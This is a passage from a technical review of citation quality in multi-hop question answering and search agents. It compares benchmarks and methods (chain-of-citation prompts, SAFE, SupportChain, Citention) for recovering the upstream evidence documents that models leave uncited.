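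On MuSiQue, the pattern also depends heavily on Phi-4, Phi-4-Mini and Qwen3-0.6B, which were missing 0.5 to 0.8 citations and had precisions of 65% to 73%. Buchmann and Gurevych exclude Llama-3.2-1B from the correlation as an outlier. The other 14 models had precisions between 85% and 93%, which had little relation to how many citations they were missing.

The results for Phi-4 and Mistral Small look like a trade-off between recall and precision, since Phi-4 found more of the evidence but made more wrong citations when it failed. But GPT-5.2 had higher recall than both and was also more precise when it failed.

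### When a better model improves both

We can picture a model as ranking the documents by how likely they are to be needed and citing those above a cutoff. If the ranking stays the same, lowering the cutoff gives higher recall and usually lower precision. A better model can improve the ranking. If it ranks document [2] directly after [4], citing two documents gives full recall with no loss of precision.

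Results from 2024 already showed large differences of this kind. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, introduced a benchmark called LongBench-Cite, which includes 200 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o judged the citations, giving half marks for recall when they supported only part of a statement. The HotpotQA results, in percent, were:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 30.9 |
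| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.4 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| LongCite-8B | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| LongCite-9B | 61.8 | 78.8 |

GPT-4o had higher recall than Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly lower precision, but most of the other comparisons show no trade-off. LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite, had far better recall and precision than the original. It did so with shorter citations than GPT-4o's, averaging 85 tokens across the whole benchmark compared with 220. Some of the gain over the original Llama model probably came from learning the citation format, which open models often got wrong.

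On the multi-hop questions in L-CiteEval, the number of citations is a poor guide to precision or recall. Tang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited more passages per statement than GPT-4o (2.4 compared with 1.7) and had higher precision (66.9% compared with 57.5%) but lower recall (55.6% compared with 58.5%), although citing more would be expected to raise recall and lower precision. Claude still had higher precision and lower recall when GPT-4o judged the citations instead of the entailment model. Qwen2.5-3B also cited more passages than GPT-4o, at 2.0 per statement, but its precision was 13.2% and its recall was 8.0%.

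Removing distractors can also help. Tang and colleagues used a search method to keep only the 32 passages most relevant to each HotpotQA question, which cut the text by about four fifths. Citation F1 rose from 54.9 to 62.2 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 40.8 to 49.8 for the 8B model. They report only F1 for this test, so it is unclear whether precision and recall both improved.

### Generative and post-hoc citation

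Saxena and colleagues report a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. In their account, post-hoc methods cite more of the relevant sources and generative methods are more precise. The table shows their most advanced method of each kind, both using Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | generative | 100.0 | 88.1 | 27.2 |
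| FEVER | post-hoc | 82.7 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| ALCE | generative | 23.9 | 18.0 | 37.2 |
| ALCE | post-hoc | 62.6 | 31.8 | 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | generative | 15.5 | 10.1 | 65.2 |
| LongBench-Cite | post-hoc | 43.5 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

These figures don't show a consistent trade-off. On FEVER, the generative method had higher precision and recall, and was worse only on coverage, which the paper barely distinguishes from recall. On ALCE, the post-hoc method was better on all three measures. LongBench-Cite does show a trade-off between precision and recall, but there the post-hoc method was more precise.

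Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes uses. That may be reasonable for answers that rest on a single document, but they don't report results for multi-hop questions separately, and post-hoc matching is weak when the evidence spans a chain of documents.

A method can also locate passages more precisely while getting worse at choosing documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compares plain prompting with a post-hoc step that matches each quotation to the closest passage in its source. On biomedical questions, this step raised Qwen3-8B's F1 for finding the right passage from 6.2 to 24.2 but lowered its F1 for citing the right document from 58.1 to 49.3. The effect was the opposite with Gemma 3 12B, so this trade-off also depends on the model.

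### How long should a cited passage be?

Precision also depends on the length of the passage each citation points to. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the sources for 585 LongBench-Cite questions into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then answered the questions and cited the passages. Because citing a longer passage covers more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

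In 16 comparisons, one for each model at each of four amounts of cited text, the shortest passages never had the highest F1. Passages of four to eight sentences did best in 12 of them. Choosing the best length instead of the shortest raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Using each model's best overall length for citations changed answer correctness by between -2.3% and +4.4%.

For multi-hop questions, the number of separate passages seems to matter more than their length. The table shows this by rearranging the HotpotQA results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each figure is a citation F1, and each row covers statements that cited a similar amount of text.

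| Sentences cited in total | 1 passage | 2–3 passages | 4–7 passages | 8–15 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.516 | 0.380 | 0.524 | – |
| 8–15 | 0.482 | 0.510 | 0.561 | 0.389 |
| 16–31 | 0.459 | 0.565 | 0.602 | 0.315 |
| 32–63 | 0.467 | 0.586 | 0.608 | 0.377 |

Citing four to seven passages worked best in every row, although the passages were one sentence long in the top row and eight in the bottom row. A single citation probably did worse because one passage rarely contains two facts from different articles. With 8 to 15 passages, the model had to make many small choices, and F1 was lowest in each row where that number occurred. However, the models chose how many passages to cite, so statements with many citations may have been harder to support.

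Some of the benefit of longer passages comes from the scoring, which counts a passage as relevant if any part of it is. If one of four sentences is relevant, citing them separately gives a precision of 25%, while citing them as one passage gives 100%, even though the reader has to read the same text.

Wang and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't explain their results, because recall is judged on all the cited text together and usually falls when passages become very long. That is a good explanation of why the longest passages do worse, but not of why medium passages beat short ones. In 7 of the 16 comparisons, recall was highest with the shortest passages analysed, so the improvement in F1 there must have come mainly from precision.

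Passage length can change which model scores higher. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher F1 than GPT-OSS-120B with two-sentence passages (0.54 vs. 0.39) but a lower F1 with four-sentence passages (0.55 vs. 0.69).

### Checking a needless source or finding a missing one

Two sets of citations can have the same F1 score but require very different amounts of work from the reader. Suppose a model cites only [4] for the Kinshasa question, and the reader doesn't know the capital of the DR Congo. If the reader opens the other 19 documents in random order, they will open ten on average to find [2]. Paragraphs in MuSiQue average 82 words, so that is about 820 words of reading.

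Now suppose the model cites [4] and three candidates for the missing link, one of which is [2]. On average, the reader will find [2] after opening two of the candidates and reading about 160 words. The F1 is 2/3, as in the previous case. With NeoQA's longer articles, which average 283 words, the reader would read about 570 words, compared with about 2,800 in the previous case.

A real reader could often do better than a random search, for example by looking for "DR Congo" in the text. But the reader doesn't know whether the missing document is there, and might reasonably give up after ten.

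Needless citations are a bigger problem when there are many of them. When the models in the granularity study cited single sentences and used 8 to 15 of them, they cited about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% were relevant. A reader would have to look up nine sentences to find about three useful ones. While checking citations by hand, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond very short passages to judge a claim. With passages of 16 sentences or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They did not measure how long this took, and they regard the effect on human checking as an open question.

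For chains of two to four short documents, a complete set is probably worth one or two extra citations. A score that reflected this would give recall more weight than F1 does, as the standard variant F2 does. On a two-link chain, a second citation is worth adding under F2 if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of being correct, compared with one in three under F1.

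## Do search agents cite the documents that led them to the answer?

A search agent starts with only the question and has to find each document in the chain itself, searching and reading the results until it is ready to answer. If it cites only the report of the coup when it answers the Kinshasa question, it may have read the document about the capital and not cited it, or it may never have retrieved that document. An agent that already knows the capital can search for a coup in Kinshasa straight away, and so never retrieve the document that it would have left uncited in CiteControl.

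Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separates the two losses with a simple identity. If $E$ is the evidence set, $R$ the documents the agent retrieved and $C$ the documents it cited, then

$$\frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|} = \frac{|R \cap E|}{|E|} \times \frac{|C \cap E|}{|R \cap E|}$$

Citation recall is retrieval recall multiplied by the share of retrieved evidence that the agent cites. An agent that retrieves three of four needed documents and cites two of those three has a citation recall of 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2.

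### The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured both factors. The benchmark, released that August, has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to look for pages that support each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and marking the supporting passages. The final set has an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question, of which 2.9 contain the answer. Chen and colleagues call the documents that contain the answer gold documents, and we call them answer documents. A document can contain the answer without stating it. For example, if the answer is that an author has seven publications, a page that lists all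 seven is an answer document.

One question asks for the title of a publication with three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The evidence is a page about the publication, on the science of bread making, and a profile page for each of those two authors. A reader needs the profiles to check the answer, but an agent could find the publication first and look up its authors afterwards. So although the labels separate answer documents from other evidence, they don't show which documents led the agent to the answer.

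The agents' search tool returns five documents at a time and shows the first 512 tokens of each. The prompt instructs the agent to write an explanation with citations as well as a short answer, so the agent can cite the evidence for each clue in the explanation. CiteControl's one-phrase answers have no place for these citations.

### How much of the evidence do agents cite?

The table gives results with the stronger search method, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in percent. All the agents ran in August 2025.

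| Agent | Evidence retrieved | Answers with citations | Citation precision | Citation recall, answers with citations | Citation recall, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 98.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| o3 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.6 | 76.9 | 60.8 | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50.8 | 86.1 | 58.9 | 42.6 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.3 | 90.7 | 52.4 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
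| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 | 41.5 | 24.6 |

In the last two columns, the higher citation recall figures come from the 2025 version of the paper and the lower ones from the ACL conference version (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying the 2025 recall by the share of answers with citations gives the 2026 figure in every row, so the 2025 averages evidently left out answers with no citations. Retrieval recall covers all the questions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could appear to cite more of the evidence (41.5%) than it retrieved (35.3%).

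Only the last column is comparable with retrieval recall. GPT-5 failed to retrieve 21% of the evidence and retrieved but did not cite another 18%. For o3, the loss after retrieval was 29 points, or 17 using the 2025 figure.

Some of o3's loss may come from questions it couldn't answer. With BM25, a weaker search method, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 49.3%, and the share of its answers with citations fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. These two drops would make sense together if o3 often cited nothing when it found no answer.

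These averages put an upper limit on filtered recall, although they include wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. Even if its wrong answers had cited no evidence, recall on its correct answers could be at most 61.1/70.1, or 87%. The same calculation gives a limit of 69% for o3. Both agents therefore did not cite some of the labelled evidence on questions they got right, although they may not have retrieved all of it.

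Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognise that a retrieved document is useful, but an agent is not at fault for leaving out a document if it never saw the useful part. The documents average more than 5,000 words, and the agent saw only the beginning of each. A document counts as retrieved even if the supporting passage came later. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any gold document.

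### Are the missing documents the upstream ones?

Questions have an average of 2.9 answer documents and 6.1 evidence documents, so an agent that cited every answer document and nothing else would have a recall of about 48%. GPT-5's recall of 62.3% is well above that, which suggests that it also cited other evidence. The comparison is rough because 48% is a ratio of averages, which can differ from the average of each question's ratio. For example, suppose one question has two evidence documents, both of which are answer documents, and another has ten, of which two are answer documents. The ratio of averages is 33%, but an agent that cited only the answer documents would have an average recall of 60%.

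Even an exact recall figure for this agent would not show which documents GPT-5 left out. A recall of 62.3% corresponds to about 3.8 documents per question. GPT-5 could reach that by citing all 2.9 answer documents and 0.9 of the 3.2 others, or all 3.2 others and 0.6 of the answer documents. It would be leaving out most of the supporting evidence in the first case and only answer documents in the second.

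Some of the omissions may also be harmless, because one answer document is often enough. An agent that cited one answer document and all the other evidence would usually give readers everything they need, but its recall would be only about 69%.

Answering this question requires calculating citation recall separately for answer documents and other evidence, which neither version of the paper does. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* scores search methods against both labels but has no citation scores for agents. The labels are public, so anyone who kept the agents' answers could easily do the calculation.

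Scores for search methods suggest that retrieval may already favour answer documents before the agent decides what to cite. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, the top 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B included 55.8% of the answer documents and 47.7% of all evidence, so recall for the other evidence must have been lower, at roughly 40%. On MuSiQue, by contrast, the answer document was the hardest to retrieve. BrowseComp questions describe the answer through several clues, so a page about the answer may match more of the question. However, agents write their own queries and may retrieve more of the other evidence that way.

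### Evidence that agents never find

Retrieval on BrowseComp-Plus has improved quickly. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that runs an agent's searches and returns short snippets from the best-matching passages. In its November 2026 results, GPT-5.4 retrieved 94.5% of the evidence and answered 94.9% of the questions correctly.

They did not measure citations. If GPT-5.4 cited the same share of its retrieved evidence as GPT-5 did (77%), its citation recall would be about 73%. Roughly four fifths of the evidence it failed to cite would then be evidence it had retrieved, compared with slightly under half for GPT-5. As retrieval improves, leaving out retrieved documents becomes the main reason evidence goes uncited, unless citation has improved too.

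Retrieval is still the larger problem in some settings. On 232 questions over six million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 retrieved 57.9% of the evidence. *TaxoBench* (January 2026) measured what share of the papers cited by experts an agent could find. The best agent, o3, found 20.9%, and three newer agents found at most 25.1% in a later test.

An agent can have low retrieval recall and still find the facts it needs. Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 57 questions using a collection of 553 million documents. It retrieved only 20.4% of the labelled evidence but answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, because many documents repeated the same facts.

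Results on the original collection suggest the same. According to data from Tevatron, GPT-5 with a commercial search engine retrieved 80.3% of the evidence in October 2025 and answered 73.3% of the questions correctly. In December, another team's system with the same model and search engine retrieved 48.9% and answered 77.1% correctly. Unless the teams logged retrieved documents differently, the second agent often reached the right answer while missing much of the labelled evidence. It may have answered some questions from memory, since GPT-5 answered 26.2% of them without any search.

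Some agents miss evidence because they stop too soon. In *AgentHop* (September 2026), agents search for scientific papers by following citations, and some questions have more than one target. All 19 models had lower recall on these questions than on those with one target. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 stopped too soon in 34% to 44% of their failures on multi-target questions. Other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, usually kept reading even after they had found every target.

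The needed pages that search agents miss are often linked from pages in their earlier search results. *DetouR* (November 2026) examined the needed pages that four agents never retrieved. On HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of them were linked from a page in the top three results of an earlier search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the range was 39% to 78%, counting a mention of the page's title as a link.

Developers may also choose not to pursue the whole chain. Chroma (2026), a company that sells search infrastructure, released a search agent in March that passes documents to a separate model, which writes the answer. Chroma counts a search as successful once the agent returns a document with the final answer, and says it deliberately did not optimise the agent to check every clue. That is reasonable if the user only wants an answer, but the writing model can't cite earlier documents in the chain if the agent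 doesn't pass them on.

Evidence can also be lost in this handover, so both Chroma and *Harness-1* (June 2026) measure recall twice, once for the documents the agent encountered and once for those it kept. The Harness-1 agent kept an average of 73% of the needed documents across eight benchmarks.

### Evidence lost in the writing

In a July 2026 experiment, Chaganti used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write cited briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from the title and abstract of a paper, and the evidence set was the papers that paper cited, 17.7 on average. The model retrieved 43% of the evidence set and cited 91% to 93% of what it retrieved, so nearly all the papers missing from its briefs were ones it hadn't retrieved. Chaganti concludes that better retrieval is the only remaining way to improve citation of the right sources.

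That conclusion is too strong. When Chaganti gave the model all the evidence papers, it cited only 60% to 63% of them. Better retrieval would raise citation recall, but the share of retrieved evidence that the model leaves uncited would grow from under a tenth to well over a third. The test also involves citing many parallel sources, which is easier in one respect than citing a chain because each paper can support its own sentence.

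Larger models lose material at this stage too. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) compared what seven models had retrieved for 24 research tasks with what their reports covered. Qwen3.8 Max retained the largest share, 65.6% of the required points that its retrieved material fully covered. This measures content rather than citations, but a report that leaves out a fact has no sentence in which to cite the source.

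Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (August 2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Typically, a searcher extracts text from web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The study scores citations by whether the cited source entails the claim, not against an annotated evidence set.

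For each sentence an agent writes, their method finds the supporting passages in that agent's input. If the input doesn't support the sentence, it counts as a hallucination. If the input does support it, the agent can still make one of three citation errors: relying on input that had no citation, giving no citation itself, or citing only some of the sources it needed.

The third error is the closest to a missing link. Suppose the orchestrator receives two notes, "Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo [2]" and "There was a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004 [4]". It writes that the coup in the capital was on 28 March 2004 and cites only [4]. The test removes the note that cites [2] and checks whether the remaining note still supports the sentence. It doesn't, so the test records insufficient citations and attributes the error to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had written "Kinshasa"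 instead of "the capital", the sentence would have passed, as it would under ALCE.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of three systems tested, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes of the three kinds. These figures are based on 20 research tasks and an automatic judge that matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

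The method may also attribute missing sources to the orchestrator when they were lost earlier. If the orchestrator uses a researcher's note that has lost its citation, the error counts as the orchestrator's, on the grounds that it should not have used uncited material. In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, though many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report.

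Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes that need no training. They told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets. These changes raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 points without making the reports worse. Training agents with a reward for citing every link might help more.

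## Can the missing documents be recovered without retraining the model?

There are two main ways to recover the upstream documents a model tends to omit. One is to make the model write out every link in the chain, so that each document has a sentence to support. The other is to leave the answer unchanged and score every document for relevance afterwards. Scoring has good evidence on citation recall, but tests of writing out the links have mostly measured whether the answers improved.

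### Asking for a citation at every step

In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested two prompts that make a model explain its reasoning before it answers. The chain-of-citation prompt instructs the model to cite a document for every factual claim. The chain-of-quote prompt also requires a word-for-word quotation from each document.

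For the Kinshasa question, a chain-of-citation prompt might read: "Use only the documents. Explain step by step how you reach the answer, cite a document for each fact, and put the answer last. When was there a coup in the capital of the DR Congo?" A complete response would be: "The capital of the DR Congo is Kinshasa [2]. There was a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004 [4]. The answer is: 28 March 2004."

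If the model left out [2], the first sentence would have no citation, which a reader or a simple program could notice.

With chain-of-quote, the model would also copy the words in [2] that identify the capital. This saves the reader from opening the document, but only if the quotation contains the relevant fact. In the paper's example, the model correctly names Island Records as Bon Jovi's record label but quotes only "Bounce is the eighth studio album by American", which ends before any mention of a label.

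The table shows how often two older models gave exactly the right answer on MuSiQue, in percent:

| Prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Claude-instant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.8 | 26.2 |
| Reasoning without citations | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| Chain-of-citation | 37.0 | 32.2 |
| Chain-of-quote | 36.4 | 30.2 |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's improvement came from writing out the reasoning, while Claude-instant improved only when it also had to cite. Banerjee and colleagues likewise describe citation as a scaffold for reasoning. But these figures measure answers, not citations. Li and colleagues also plot citation recall for three small open models that they prompted without fine-tuning, but they give exact figures only for a model they fine-tuned.

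They also found that a prompted model can leave out steps even when its answer is right. To create training data, they gave ChatGPT the chain-of-quote prompt for 5,000 MuSiQue questions and kept the 1,358 responses that had the right answer and passed several checks on the citations and quotations. A student examined 100 of these and found faulty reasoning in 19, usually because a step was missing. The paper's percentages work out to faulty reasoning on 9 of 76 two-step questions, 7 of 18 three-step questions and 3 of 6 four-step questions.

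The checks removed responses that cited an unnecessary document, but not responses that cited too few. A response could therefore skip a step, leave that step's document uncited and still pass. Asking for a citation at every step evidently doesn't guarantee that the model writes every step, and the problem seems to get worse as chains get longer.

### Rejecting a step that skips a link

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model, the verifier, to catch such gaps. The answering model writes one step at a time. A step that takes a fact from the documents must contain only that fact and name the passage it came from. The verifier either accepts the step or returns feedback on what is wrong and how to fix it. The answering model can retry up to three times.

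One error the verifier checks for is "premature attribution", which means giving a fact about an entity before showing how that entity relates to the question. If the model starts its answer to the Kinshasa question with "According to Passage 4, there was a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004", the verifier should reject this step and prompt the model to identify the capital first. The model would then write "According to Passage 2, Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo" before returning to the coup.

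In a real example from the paper, the question asks which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model started with Chester Withey's date of death, without establishing that he directed one of the films. The verifier sent it back to the passage that names him as the director. When the model checked its own steps instead, it accepted this one, never cited the passages that name the directors, and answered with a director's name rather than a film.

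Across five answering models and three datasets, SAFE raised average answer accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. The baseline models also wrote one step at a time, so the gain came from SAFE's verifier. Having the models check themselves lowered the overall average slightly, to 75.2%.

Kwon and colleagues did not measure citation recall, although they could have done so by comparing the passages named in the steps with the annotated evidence. Their test was easier than CiteControl because each question came with 10 passages instead of 20, and because they excluded the 14% of MuSiQue questions for which an automatic check found no complete chain of evidence.

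SAFE leaves the answering model unchanged but uses a trained verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B that Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples of steps. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. In a test with 100 questions per dataset, GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, but its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 82% to 80%.

### Searching for each link separately

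Gu (2026), in *SupportChain*, has the model split the question into sub-questions before it reads any documents. The system then runs a separate search for each sub-question. From the results, the model must return a passage number, one sentence copied from that passage and a short answer. For the Kinshasa question, the record might look like this:

| Sub-question | Passage | Copied sentence | Answer |
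|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the DR Congo? | [2] | "Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo." | Kinshasa |
| When was there a coup in #1? | [4] | "A coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004." | 28 March 2004 |

The system replaces #1 with "Kinshasa" before the second search, so the query contains the bridge entity, which an ordinary search query lacks.

SupportChain runs the chain more than once and combines the answers, giving more weight to runs that look reliable. With Qwen3.5-9B, it reached an answer F1 of 63.0 on MuSiQue, compared with 45.8 for HippoRAG 2, which searches a graph of facts extracted from the documents. A single run of SupportChain reached 59.8, so most of the improvement came from the chain, not from combining runs.

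On MuSiQue, 95.6% of the steps quoted a sentence that appears word for word in the cited passage, so the model rarely invented quotations. But a real sentence can still be the wrong evidence. One question depends on which leader was visiting Ukraine. The model chose Pope John Paul II, based on a real sentence about his upcoming meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev. The visitor was Gorbachev, and the final answer was wrong.

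Gu reports a recall of 81.6% for needed passages on MuSiQue, compared with 74.0% for HippoRAG 2. This is recall for retrieval rather than citation, because it covers the five passages that the model sees when it writes the final answer, whether or not a step quoted them. The final answer can also differ from the answer to the last sub-question, and the quotations then support a different answer from the one the reader gets.

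### Do better answers come with better citations?

It would be convenient if answer accuracy could stand in for citation recall, but the two can improve by very different amounts. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) measured both, comparing direct answers with those from its own method, EIR, on 1,000 questions per dataset. Its citation score, Support F1, compares the cited evidence with the annotated evidence. The MuSiQue results, in percent, were:

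| Model | Exact answers, direct → EIR | Support F1, direct → EIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.7 | 48.8 → 67.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 19.5 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 62.5 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's answers improved far more than Haiku's, but its citations improved much less. A 12-point gain in answer accuracy, like SAFE's on MuSiQue, is therefore weak evidence of how many upstream documents the model now cites.

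These scores include questions that the models got wrong, so they don't show how much citation improved on correct answers. F1 also combines precision and recall, so some of the gain may come from fewer wrong citations. The clearest test would be to run the MuSiQue questions in CiteControl with a chain-of-citation prompt, pool the citations from all the steps, and compare the filtered recall with that of the one-phrase format. This would need only a new prompt and a program to collect the citations.

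### How Citention scores the documents

Buchmann and Gurevych take the other approach with a system called Citention. After a model answers, Citention gives each document several scores, based on the citations the model wrote, the model's attention and two search methods. It then adds up each document's scores and cites the documents with the highest totals.

The generation score is the probability that the model assigned to a citation when writing it. A citation such as "[4]" may consist of several tokens, so Citention takes the geometric mean of their probabilities:

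$$M_{\text{gen}}(s) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the citation to document $s$. If the three tokens in "[4]" had probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the score would be about 0.90. A document that the model didn't cite gets 0, so this score alone can't recover a missing document.

The attention score measures how much the model attends to a document while writing the answer. For attention head $d$, it is

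$$M_d(s) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|} a_d(r_i, s_j)$$

where $a_d(r_i, s_j)$ is the attention from the answer's $i$-th token to the document's $j$-th token. Each answer token divides a total of 1 among all the text before it. A score of 0.3 therefore means that, on average, 30% of the head's attention went to that document.

A large model has many heads, and some are much better than others at finding evidence. Citention multiplies each head's score by a weight $\theta_d$ and adds up the results. Buchmann and Gurevych compare three ways of setting the weights:

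- ICR gives every head the same weight.
- QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads (depending on the size of the model) that gave relevant documents the highest scores on 150 training examples.
- AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed to predict the effect of deleting a document, learns a separate weight for each head.

The search scores come from BM25 and Dragon, which use both the question and the answer as the query, while the attention scores start only from the answer.

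The total is a weighted sum of the individual scores,

$$M(s) = \sum_i w_i M_i(s) + b$$

in which a linear model learns the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ from training examples. Here is a made-up calculation for the Kinshasa question, using one attention method and one search method:

| Score | Weight | [2], the capital | [3], a distractor | [4], the coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
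| Attention | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Search | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The model cited only [4], and its attention does not distinguish [2] from the distractor. The search score moves [2] into second place because the question mentions the DR Congo.

### Citention's results on MuSiQue

The table gives filtered recall on MuSiQue, in percent. The "attention" column shows the best of the three weightings for each model.

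| Model | Generation | Attention | Dragon | Generation + attention | Generation + search | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.9 | 65.4 | 74.4 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
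| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

The full combination had the highest recall for every model. It raised recall from 54.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B. The models that cited worst on their own gained the most, but for some of them a simpler fix worked nearly as well. Dragon alone reached 74.4% recall on the questions Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly, less than a point below the full combination.

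Attention added little for Qwen3-32B once the system had the generation and search scores (84.6% compared with 85.4%). On NeoQA, including attention made the results slightly worse for all three Qwen models. This may be partly because Buchmann and Gurevych had only 264 NeoQA questions for setting the weights, compared with almost 16,000 for MuSiQue.

### Attention finds the answer document and search finds the others

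The methods combine well because they find different documents in the chain. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, attention improved recall most at hop 0, the document that contains the answer. Dragon was the strongest method for the earlier hops.

The attention method starts from the words of the answer, so it can fail when no document contains those words, as with the yes/no questions in BoolQ-M. With equal weights on all heads, it found the evidence for only 15% of the questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, although the model's own citations were right 99.9% of the time. On RepliQA, a dataset whose answers appear word for word in the evidence, the same method scored 99.0%.

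However, the choice of heads can matter a lot. For Llama-3.1-8B, QR and AT2 both reached 99.9% on BoolQ-M. Some heads must therefore connect an answer to evidence that doesn't contain the answer's words, at least when the evidence is easy to tell apart from the distractors.

Buchmann and Gurevych say search does better on earlier links because it uses the question. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) supports this explanation. For 543 bridge questions from HotpotQA, it measured how well vector similarity separates the needed paragraphs from distractors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the earlier paragraph and 0.796 for the paragraph with the answer. In the paper's example, the answer is in a paragraph about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names.

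A better system would probably weight the methods differently for each link. Citention uses the same weights for every document in a dataset. Buchmann and Gurevych describe their results as a lower bound on what combining scores can achieve.

### Hiding the reasoning text

The Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Buchmann and Gurevych found that attention identifies evidence better when this reasoning is masked. This is probably because the answer repeats something in the reasoning. If the model has already written "the coup was on 28 March 2004", it can copy the date from there and attend less to document [4].

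Masking helps with that problem, but it also discards potentially useful information. The reasoning may be the only place where the model wrote that Kinshasa is the capital. Attention from that sentence to the documents might lead to [2], just as attention from the date leads to [4]. Citention does not try this. Tracing attention from the reasoning would combine the two approaches, because the model would write out the link and the scoring would find its source.

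### How many documents should the system cite?

On the CiteControl questions, Citention cites one more document than the evidence set contains. In the made-up example, the Kinshasa question needs two documents, so Citention would cite three, including the distractor [3]. A real system wouldn't be given the size of the evidence set, so it would need to cite either a fixed number of documents or those above a minimum score. Buchmann and Gurevych did not test either method on MuSiQue.

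This also makes the comparison with generation somewhat unfair, since a model that writes its own citations, unlike Citention, can stop too early. When Llama-3.1-8B left out evidence, it was 1.3 citations short on average, so Citention's rule allows it about 2.3 more citations. Picking those at random from the 18 or 19 uncited documents would find roughly one in eight of the missing documents and raise recall by about 6 points, or about 3 points for Qwen3-32B. The actual gains were 26.6 points for Llama and 9.3 for Qwen, so most of the improvement comes from choosing the right documents.

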